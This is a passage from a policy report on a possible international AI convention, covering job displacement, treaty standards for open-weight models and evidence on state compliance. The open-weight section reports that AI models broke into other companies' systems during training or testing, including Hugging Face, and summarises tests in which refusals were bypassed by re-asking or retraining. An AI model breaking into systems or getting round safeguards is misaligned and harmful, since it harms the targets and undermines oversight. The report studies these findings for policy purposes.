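A wider treaty could also protect workers managed by algorithms in ordinary workplaces, where Convention No. 193 does not apply. The employer-side reply to the ILO's questionnaire opposed regulating platforms on the grounds that businesses of all kinds use algorithms, so rules for platforms alone would be uneven. The same reasoning equally supports rules for all businesses that use algorithms. Wolters Kluwer's article recommends using the convention's rights to explanation and review as a benchmark for other workplaces, though it accepts that some may need different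 rules.

The ILO could write a code on data work and algorithmic management, and the AI convention could require developers to follow its current version wherever they buy labour. Workers would keep their votes on the rules, and the duty to follow them would fall on the companies with the most money. However, the ILO would first have to accept a quick amendment procedure for AI, which it has just declined to do. The duty would also not apply to most leading developers while the United States stayed outside the convention, unless large markets required good labour conditions from companies that sell there.

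### Why job displacement is the hardest subject

Researchers do not yet agree on how many jobs AI has replaced. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

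Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 percent. Both studies can be right, because a fall in hiring of young people barely changes the average for all workers. But both measured the effects of older models, before companies could buy the AI agents of 2026.

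Besides a reliable total of job losses, a treaty would need rules for deciding when AI had caused a particular loss and who should pay for it. Suppose a German bank buys a customer-service system from an American company and ends its contract with a call centre in Manila, where 200 people lose their jobs. The bank has dismissed none of its own staff, and the American company has only sold software. The call centre has lost a customer, which happens for many reasons. The Philippines must support the unemployed workers, while the savings and profits go to Germany and the United States.

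Replacing workers with machines, as in this example, is normally legal, and many governments encourage it to raise productivity or make up for an ageing population. By contrast, a contractor that withholds wages breaks a rule that nearly every government accepts, and when a platform suspends a driver, somebody can review the decision.

Governments could still agree to give displaced workers some protection. An ILO convention of 1982 already requires employers to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities before they dismiss people for technological reasons, but only about 35 countries have ratified it. Such a duty would also miss much of what the Stanford study suggests is happening, because it applies to dismissals and not to a company's decision to stop hiring 22-year-olds.

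Retraining and income support would reach more people, but they cost public money and depend on each country's tax and welfare systems. Convention No. 193 shows how little governments will promise on this. It guarantees platform workers only the same access to social security as other workers with the same employment status, so a self-employed driver still gets no unemployment benefit in a country that doesn't provide it to the self-employed. Payments between countries, which seem necessary in the call-centre example, would be even harder to agree on.

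A common measure of displacement is a more realistic first standard. Parties could publish yearly figures on hiring and dismissals by age and occupation, using the same definitions, and ask large employers how AI had affected both. Some companies would blame AI for cuts they had planned anyway, and others would hide AI's role in theirs. But the employment figures would still show whether the American pattern among young workers was appearing elsewhere, which governments would want to know before they argued about who should pay.

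## Standards for open-source and open-weight AI

Once a company publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, people can run the model privately and change it. Inspectors can visit a data centre or an employer, but a downloaded model may be on thousands of computers whose owners the developer doesn't know. Most useful treaty requirements therefore have to apply before release. The treaty's drafters would first have to define which models count as open.

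### What "open" can mean

A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and keep others secret. The parts include the weights, the code that runs the model, the code used to train it, the training data and the documentation. A licence sets what people may do with the published parts.

People in the field use "open" to mean different things. RedMonk (2026), a technology analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" if its licence is an approved open-source one. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models published with their training data and code. A model released only as weights under a permissive licence would meet RedMonk's definition but not Lambert's.

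Two organisations have tried to define open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has defined open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group, keeps a register of open technology that helps countries develop. In 2025 it updated the nine indicators in its standard for AI after a working group made recommendations.

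| | OSI definition | Digital public goods, as the working group recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Weights, plus the code to train and run the system | The same, because a model must meet the OSI definition |
| Training data | Enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | As much data as possible; otherwise samples, synthetic data or controlled access |
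| Permitted use | Any purpose | Any purpose; no licences that ban harmful uses, because they are hard to enforce |
| Safety | No requirement | Evidence of testing, a risk assessment and a guide to responsible use |
| Public benefit | No requirement | Relevance to the UN's development goals |

An explanatory text from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, asks for "all legally shareable data", which excludes, for example, private medical records. Even so, few developers meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that OSI requires.

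The digital public goods standard is harder still to meet. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, reports that the register held 241 entries at the start of 2026. A few AI systems had tentative approval, but none had formal recognition. The study combines interviews with a survey of 37 people, so its account of what experts want is only indicative. Its main criticism, that the current pass-or-fail test works badly for systems whose parts are open to different degrees, is persuasive. Stinckwich and colleagues would instead use the Model Openness Framework, a shared list for describing which parts a developer has released.

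### Why a treaty needs its own definition

If a convention exempted "open" models from safety testing without defining "open", a company could claim the exemption by publishing its model's weights while keeping its data and training code secret. Companies already use the term loosely. Meta, for example, called its Llama models open source, although their licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

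Neither existing definition would solve this problem. OSI wrote its definition to protect users' freedom, and a very dangerous model could meet it. If the treaty exempted models that met the definition from testing, a developer could avoid testing by publishing more. If the treaty applied its safety rules only to models that met the definition, nearly every open-weight model would be exempt.

Drafters could define "open-weight" and "open-source" separately. The danger comes from the weights, so safety duties such as testing would apply to every open-weight model, meaning any model whose weights the public can download. Neither its licence nor an "open-source" label would exempt it. Lighter paperwork or public funding would go only to open-source models, whose developers also publish the code and data, because many of the benefits for research come from those.

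### The case for free release

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have to send data to its developer, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model. Users can also adapt it to a local language or a specialised task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and adds that some safety research, including its own, needs access to the weights.

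Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI paid about $85 to run one long simulated cyberattack with a closed Claude model. It estimates that the same amount of text would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Mozilla gives examples from places that large companies tend to neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so favourable examples are to be expected, but it also reports that open models reach production less often than closed ones. The obstacle developers named most often was the cost of computing.

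This matters most in poorer countries. Stinckwich and colleagues found that respondents in countries less prepared for AI cared more about free access, local languages and training. They warn that without computing power and people able to evaluate models, openness can leave a country as dependent as before. The cassava model avoids that problem because it is small. It is also far from dangerous, so a limit on the most capable open models would not apply to it.

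Free release of model weights reduces dependence on American companies but may partly replace it with dependence on Chinese ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Users can keep their copies forever but still rely on those developers for better versions.

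Some American companies make a national version of this argument. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other signatories say that US leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one frontier model. Nvidia and Dell, which also signed, sell the hardware needed to run open models.

### The case for limits

The main argument for limits is that nobody can undo a release. A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses all these options once the weights are public. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers seldom needed to do so, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, asking again a few times was enough.

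Most of the recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026.

- **Safeguards:** Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.
- **Complex attacks:** the security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of thirteen multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. That was Irregular's strongest result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
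- **Attack code:** Japan's AI Safety Institute found more than twice the previous model's ability to write it, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- **Unpatched software:** the model turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

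Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. The other three results come from groups without that interest and support the claim that the model is capable. The comparison of safeguards rests mainly on Anthropic's work, although AISI's experience with DeepSeek is consistent with it.

All of this evidence concerns what models can do in tests. It does not measure how much crime they have caused, and real networks have defenders that AISI's simulated ones lack. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it is safe, either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that at least one of their models had broken into other companies' systems during training or testing.

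One of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, while most hospitals have to wait for their suppliers.

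### Four possible standards

To carry out a treaty standard on open models, states would have to apply it to developers, people who modify the models, and websites that host them. The standards below are ordered from least to most strict.

| Standard | What the developer must do | Who else would be bound | Effect on copies already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | State which parts are open, the licence, test results and known risks | Anyone who publishes a modified version, for the changes | Developers can add missing documents |
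| Testing before release | Test the model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed | Anyone who retrains a model heavily and publishes it | Governments can still test them and warn the public |
| Staged release | Start with a controlled service or trusted partners, and publish weights later | Partners, who must keep the weights secure | None |
| Closed weights above a set level of capability | Keep the weights private | Hosting websites and cloud companies | Hosts can remove them, but private copies remain |

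Scattered developers are a problem for all four. A project might have contributors in ten countries and no company behind it. The simplest rule would put the duty on whoever first publishes the weights and make that person's home state responsible for enforcing it. If the publisher lived in a country outside the treaty or stayed anonymous, states could regulate only the websites that host the model. Those websites could refuse models without the required documents, but people could still share the files directly.

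**Documentation** takes little work and would help governments and users choose models. It would not stop a dangerous release, and developers might leave out bad results. A standard list of the parts of a model release, such as the one in the Model Openness Framework, would at least make it obvious when a developer had said nothing about its data.

**Testing before release** has to cover the worst case, because users can remove a model's safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Outsiders can also test models before release. The UK and US government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the Chinese company Moonshot AI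 was due to release the model's weights.

A test can also miss abilities that users bring out later with better tools or more training. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods for them. Open models would need a wider safety margin, because only the developer of a closed model can correct such a mistake by changing or withdrawing the model.

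**Staged release** gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. GLM-5.3 went first to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), but it was openly available by October. A treaty would have to specify what could stop the next stage, or developers could wait out the delay. Each additional partner also makes a leak more likely. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network.

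**A level above which weights stay closed** is the only one of the four that would directly prevent the most dangerous releases. The level could be a test result, which would measure the danger more directly than training compute does. For example, one of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model up to about step 11 and then stalled. A rule against publishing the weights of any model that can finish the whole attack would have allowed GLM-5.2's release, and developers would have known what result would bar a later one.

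Such a rule would be hard to maintain for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with frontier models within a year. A level that covered only a few giant models when states agreed on it could soon cover hundreds of small ones, including some from universities and start-ups. The parties might then have to police far more developers, or raise the level if defences had improved enough to make that safe.

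One large developer outside the treaty could also defeat the ban by publishing a comparable model. Most leading open models come from Chinese companies, so a ban without China would mainly stop other countries' developers from competing with them.

### How far open models lag

When a new ability appears in a closed model, governments have until it appears in an open model to prepare. Estimates of this lag differ.

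| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Best open model overall, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
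| AISI | Hacking ability, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Raschka measures the lag by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, with the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day that no better open model appeared. It therefore shrinks when each better open model is released and then grows again.

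The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, which may explain part of the difference. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months, but it tested the open models that came before GLM-5.3. It also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

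Suppose the parties to a convention vote once a year on which new abilities should trigger a release standard. A closed model first shows such an ability at a random point between two votes, and an open model matches it three months later overall, or six and a half months later in hacking. The table gives the share of cases in which the new rule would apply before the open model came out.

| Wait between the vote and legal force | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6.5 months |
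|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 54% |
| Six months | 0% | 4% |
| Eight months, the usual pace under the ozone treaty | 0% | 0% |

With an eight-month wait, the rule would take effect on average fourteen months after the closed model appeared. By then, the matching open model would have been public for seven and a half months in hacking and eleven months overall. Even a vote with immediate effect would come too late in nearly half the hacking cases.

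A yearly vote can still work if it does not have to react to each new ability. The treaty could list in advance the abilities that worry governments, such as carrying out a full network attack, and require developers to test for them from the first day. The yearly meeting would then update the tests' tasks and pass marks. Between meetings, a technical panel could announce that a closed model had shown one of the listed abilities and warn that an open model might have it within months.

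The panel's warning would come earlier if companies reported what their unreleased models could do. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores with private models before the public ones appeared. If a company had a model two months before launch, prompt reporting would extend a three-month warning to five months.

### Policy in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has the clearest legal definition of an open model. Its AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation requirements if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model's training compute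 exceeds a set threshold. Developers of those models must test them and report serious incidents, whether or not the models are open.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 close several loopholes. A licence that bars commercial use or charges companies above a certain size does not qualify as open. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Publishing weights on a website that Europeans can use can count as placing the model on the EU market, so the AI Act can apply to a developer in Beijing, although it would be harder to fine one with no assets in Europe.

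**The United States** had left open models out of its main testing scheme as of August 2026. President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government testing in June, and officials presented it to companies on 4 August. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Chinese open-weight models were also exempt, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Nearly all of the American technology industry opposed mandatory tests for open and closed models, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had wanted.

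The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open models. The government has not published the framework, and critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) fear that it could quietly decide which companies get a head start. Meanwhile, the government has promoted American open models, which is one of the aims of its AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over accusations that they had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. It describes a response built on technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition. Z.ai, the developer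 of the GLM models, had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons.

**China** regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to people in China, and exclude research that the public cannot use. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. The rules set no separate test for publishing weights that people abroad will download. The government also promotes open-source AI as industrial policy, and at the UN it can present open models as help for developing countries.

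The United States, China and the EU all favour open models to some degree, but only the EU legally requires tests for the most powerful ones. A global ban on publishing the weights of models above some level has little support in Washington or Beijing. The EU's approach is a more likely basis for a treaty, because it reduces paperwork for open developers but still requires dangerous models to be tested. However, the United States, which has so far left open models without even voluntary testing, would have to accept duties for them, and China would have to accept duties that fell mostly on its own companies.

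A common rule could begin with models that are already public, since government institutes can test them without the developer's permission. The American and Japanese institutes have each published results on GLM-5.3. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had also assessed GLM-5.2, as had AISI. The institutes use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their findings. The parties could agree to run one shared test on every leading open-weight model within, say, thirty days of its release and publish the score.

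That standard would bind only governments, so scattered developers could not evade it. Chinese institutes could use the same test on American models such as Amazon's Ergo, which would make the arrangement look less like a campaign against Chinese companies. Copies already released would remain in circulation, but hospitals and software makers would learn within a month what attackers could now do, and developers would know which test their next model would face. Some might then let the institutes run it before release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

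## Whether states would comply with standards that keep changing

A shared test for open-weight models would bind only governments, and governments do not always keep their agreements. Rules that change every year also give them more to keep up with. Aviation is the best place to see how frequent changes affect compliance, because its standards change often and its UN agency, ICAO, audits almost every country.

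### Evidence on whether treaties work

The largest review of treaties' effects is discouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published it in 2022 as "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". They looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effect among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team converted the results to a common scale so that they could compare effects on trade with effects on health.

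Treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims. In the other five subjects (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable benefit on average, and some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

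Even if the average environmental treaty achieves little, individual treaties can succeed. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol originally set out to control.

The team also compared four features that treaties use to hold states to account: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. An AI convention that relied on national reports and friendly reviews would therefore depend on features for which the team found no benefit.

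The team chose this comparison in advance, in its 2016 research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. The finding still deserves some caution, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they intend to keep anyway. If so, adding penalties to an AI convention would improve compliance less than the review implies, and could put some governments off joining.

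The team also found that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups, such as the parties to a universal convention, weaken a text to reach consensus. Effects were largest when measured around the time of signing and much smaller at ratification, and the team found none at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the attention and contacts that come with negotiation may matter more than the legal duty. A convention that regularly renegotiated its standards might therefore benefit, although an annual vote on test scores would get far less attention than the signing of a new treaty.

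Newer work is slightly more hopeful. Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* followed six international environmental organisations and the countries they worked with from 2008 to 2018. When an organisation performed better, fine-particle air pollution fell in the countries it worked with, though going from the worst performance to the best lowered predicted pollution by only about 3 percent. Organisations with more money and more independence from governments performed better, which supports giving an AI treaty's technical body both. The results do not show whether countries would have done worse without the organisations.

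### Notifying differences from aviation standards

ICAO members can depart from a standard if they notify the organisation, but many notify nothing. In 2018 ICAO reported that it received fewer than 50 replies when it wrote to its 192 members about amendments to its annex on border formalities, so about three-quarters had not said whether they would comply. ICAO also did not know how far many countries had implemented most of the annex. The reply figure covers only one of ICAO's 19 annexes, and replies were more common when a letter asked about particular standards.

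The notices that do arrive are hard to interpret. A state may report few differences because it never checked its rules against the standards, or many because it checked carefully and its rules are stricter, which ICAO's guidance also requires it to report.

The ICAO Council's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* called states' notification of differences between their rules and ICAO's standards "far from satisfactory". Most states that failed to notify had no working procedure for comparing their rules with the new text. The Council also blamed the number of amendments, and said that states found it even harder to keep up when a change required new spending or industrial arrangements. In some instances, ICAO itself took an average of 22 months after an amendment applied to publish the differences. If standards were amended every year,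 a list published that late would already be out of date.

The Council's remedies included an online filing system and a proposed limit of one amendment per annex each calendar year. Filing is still difficult even for well-staffed governments. In July 2025, officials from 15 European countries attended a workshop on how to file, according to the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2025).

An AI convention could require every party to state on one form, after each revision, whether it already complies, will comply by a given date, or refuses. The secretariat would publish the answers within a week and list the governments that had not replied. Without that list, other parties could not tell a government that had done nothing from one in full compliance.

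### What safety audits have found

Auditors can check what governments leave out of their notices. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how its safety auditors go through a standard list of questions about a country's aviation laws, staff, inspections and handling of known problems. The country's score drops for each question on which they find too little evidence of compliance.

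At the end of 2024, the average score in ICAO's safety audits was 67.71 percent, according to ICAO (2025). Of the 187 countries audited since the programme began, 133 scored at least 60 percent. Countries were weakest at fixing safety problems they already knew about, where the average was 57 percent. Compliance with ICAO's security standards, which a separate programme measures, was about 71 percent. So the typical country falls well short of full compliance even in a field where governments broadly agree and have worked together for eighty years.

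Average scores rose by nearly 8 points between 2014 and 2024 and reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. But in the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A country can lose a good inspectorate when its engineers leave.

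Flying is nevertheless very safe, with four fatal accidents in 38 million airline flights in 2025. ICAO partly credits its audits, but airlines and aircraft makers have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. AI developers have weaker reasons to prevent harm from a model when most of it would fall on other people, so an AI convention might get worse results from the same level of compliance.

Audits are also too infrequent to keep up with rules that change every year. ICAO completed 36 full safety audits in three years, and at that rate it would need about 16 years to visit all 193 members, although it visits riskier countries more often and makes shorter checks between audits. Governments can also delay audits, and they asked to postpone about 30 percent of the security audits planned for those years. AI auditors could not check every revision in every country. They would do better to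 check whether a country has staff to adopt revisions, and then test one or two recent revisions as a sample.

### The United States and the 2024 health regulations

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks that could cross borders. Amendments bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, much like tacit acceptance in shipping. Amendments adopted by consensus in 2024 (New India Abroad, 2025) created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Biden administration had proposed amendments when the process began, according to *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, an article by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam.

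The deadline for rejecting the amendments was 19 July 2025, according to *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), from the US health department (HHS). The United States, by then under President Trump, rejected all the amendments one day before the deadline. In a joint statement, HHS and the State Department called the terms vague and objected to digital health documents and to what they saw as the WHO's influence over American health policy. Italy also refused, according to the news agency 9colonne, and C-Fam names Israel as well. The amendments took effect for most other members that September.

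In this case, the procedure worked as designed, because three refusals did not stop the others. But the period between adoption and the deadline, which is meant to let governments prepare, also gave a new government time to undo its predecessor's work. An AI convention with yearly revisions would create that opportunity every year.

The right to refuse amendments did not keep the United States in the WHO either. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal in January 2025, six months before the deadline for refusing them. HHS said the amendments would have become binding regardless of the withdrawal, which was a reason to reject them formally rather than just ignore them.

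### The effect of public lists

The Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring works because foreign banks see a listed country as riskier and more expensive to deal with, and some do less business with it. The list itself does not restrict any payment.

Researchers disagree about how much this costs a country. Kida and Paetzold's estimate of 7.6 percent of GDP is at the high end. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It looks for a sudden change at the date of listing, which helps to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the weaknesses that led to it. Some earlier studies it reviews found almost no effect. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites other studies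 that found up to 10 percent fewer incoming payments.

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the newer estimate means a loss of $130 million to $260 million. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, so this country could still be short by $39 million to $156 million after doing what the task force asked. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure whether listing reduced money laundering.

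A public list of countries that ignored AI standards would need someone to do what the banks do. Cloud companies, insurers and chip sellers might charge customers in listed countries more or ask them for extra evidence. That could put real pressure on a country that wants to host data centres, but hardly any on the United States or China, whose companies supply much of the technology. The list would also hurt a poor government that lacked the engineers to comply as much as one that chose to cheat.

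### Which tools suit which states

Members of a convention need to know why a country has fallen behind before they respond. Six countries had unresolved "significant safety concerns" in ICAO's audits at the end of 2024, including Bhutan, Liberia and Russia. Liberia, like Bhutan, has few specialists, so training would help it. Russia has many specialists, and its problem came from a government decision. After sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of foreign aircraft in 2022, Russian airlines kept the planes, and the authorities put them on the Russian register while they were still on foreign ones.

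| Tool | For a state that cannot comply | For a state that will not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Show what help it needs, but take up scarce staff | Easy to delay or fill with good news |
| Peer review by other governments | Gives advice from officials who have solved the same problem | Causes embarrassment, which some governments ignore |
| Independent audits | Produce a list of gaps that donors can pay to close | Make a refusal visible, if the state lets the auditors in |
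| Help with costs | The most useful of the five | Works only if the money depends on results |
| Suspension of votes, funding or other privileges | Usually makes the problem worse | Works only if the state values what it loses |

**Reports, reviews and audits** mainly supply information, and on their own would probably not change the behaviour of a government that had decided not to comply. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' results on oversight and transparency. Peer review is also slow. The financial task force's current round of country evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. For AI models, technical checks on computing power could eventually add evidence that does not depend on governments' own reports.

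**Help with costs** has a good record under the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they could not stop producing or using the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the 1996 deadline. After a committee of ten parties examined their case, the parties to the Protocol supported international funding for them but attached conditions, including progress reports and limits on Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia closed its last factories for them at the end of 2000, almost five years late. Funding with conditions worked on a government that was short of money and perhaps also reluctant to comply.

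Suspension has a weaker record against determined governments. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's Council in an October 2022 election, but ICAO's safety concern about Russia was still unresolved more than two years later. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The Syrian government kept obstructing the inquiry until it was overthrown in December 2024. Trade restrictions would hurt more than losing a vote if enough large markets took part.

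An AI convention could offer help as a way to distinguish states that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling. If a country missed the deadline for a new hacking test, a committee would first ask it for a plan with dates and costs, then offer money or the use of another country's laboratory. If the country accepted, it would get more time. If it turned down help that would have covered the cost, the committee could reasonably treat it as unwilling and recommend suspension. This would not work on rich countries, which can already afford the test.

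### Putting changing standards into domestic law

Even a willing government has to change its own rules each time the standards change. The EU, which has more staff for this than most countries, finds this difficult in aviation. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025), agreeing a common EU position on an ICAO amendment takes at least two to three months, but ICAO sometimes issues the final text only ten working days before the vote. European representatives once had to ask for a vote to be postponed. In about two years the EU reported ten cases in which its law differed from new standards. Some of these differences were temporary and existed only because EU legislation had not caught up. One set of notices reporting differences was submitted three weeks after the standards had begun to apply.

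A legislature can avoid repeating this work by referring to a standard "as amended". A law might require developers to pass "the convention's hacking test, as amended", and each new version would then apply at home without another vote. Since 2015, UK ministers have been able to write shipping regulations this way, so the regulations update automatically when international rules change.

The constitutional objection is that the legislature gives away its power to a body that voters cannot remove. Companies could also face penalties under a text that had not been published in their language, or that they had to buy. In Australia, regulations generally cannot adopt future changes to an outside document unless an act of parliament allows it. US federal agencies must cite a particular edition of an outside standard, and later editions do not apply.

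A US federal appeals court considered almost exactly this problem in 2006. An environmental group argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more of the pesticide methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had permitted in their yearly decisions. The court ruled that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. It reasoned that letting an international body make binding domestic law after the US had ratified a treaty would raise serious constitutional questions.

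Congress had already partly solved this problem in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to issue faster phase-out rules if the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten their schedule. An American official still signs each rule, and companies can comment on it and challenge it in court. This process adds some months, but it would probably survive legal challenges better than making the parties' changes binding automatically.

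For AI, legislatures could put the duty to test in an act and let a regulator adopt each new set of tasks and pass marks within, say, 90 days. Where the constitution permits, the act could make the new version apply automatically if the regulator did nothing. Penalties should begin only after the regulator has published the text in its own country, free of charge. The convention could help by fixing the final wording at least three months before each vote, although that would make every revision three months older when it took effect.

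### Easy opt-outs or a common rule

Easy opt-outs help keep states in a treaty. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, partly because a government that dislikes one standard can refuse it and keep the benefits of membership. Without that choice, it would have to block the standard, break it or withdraw. It might also insist on a weaker text for everyone.

Refusals accumulate with each revision. The table gives the share of parties that would have no refusal in force after ten years, assuming one revision a year and that each party is equally likely to refuse each one, whatever it did before.

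| Parties that refuse each revision | If refusals are permanent | If each refusal lapses after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% |
| 3% | 74% | 94% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% |

In practice, the same governments would often refuse repeatedly, so fewer countries would depart from the common standard, but those that did would fall further behind it. Whether or not the same governments keep refusing, an expiry date on refusals would help a great deal. A government could renew its refusal, but only publicly and with reasons. A new government could let the refusal lapse without admitting a change of policy.

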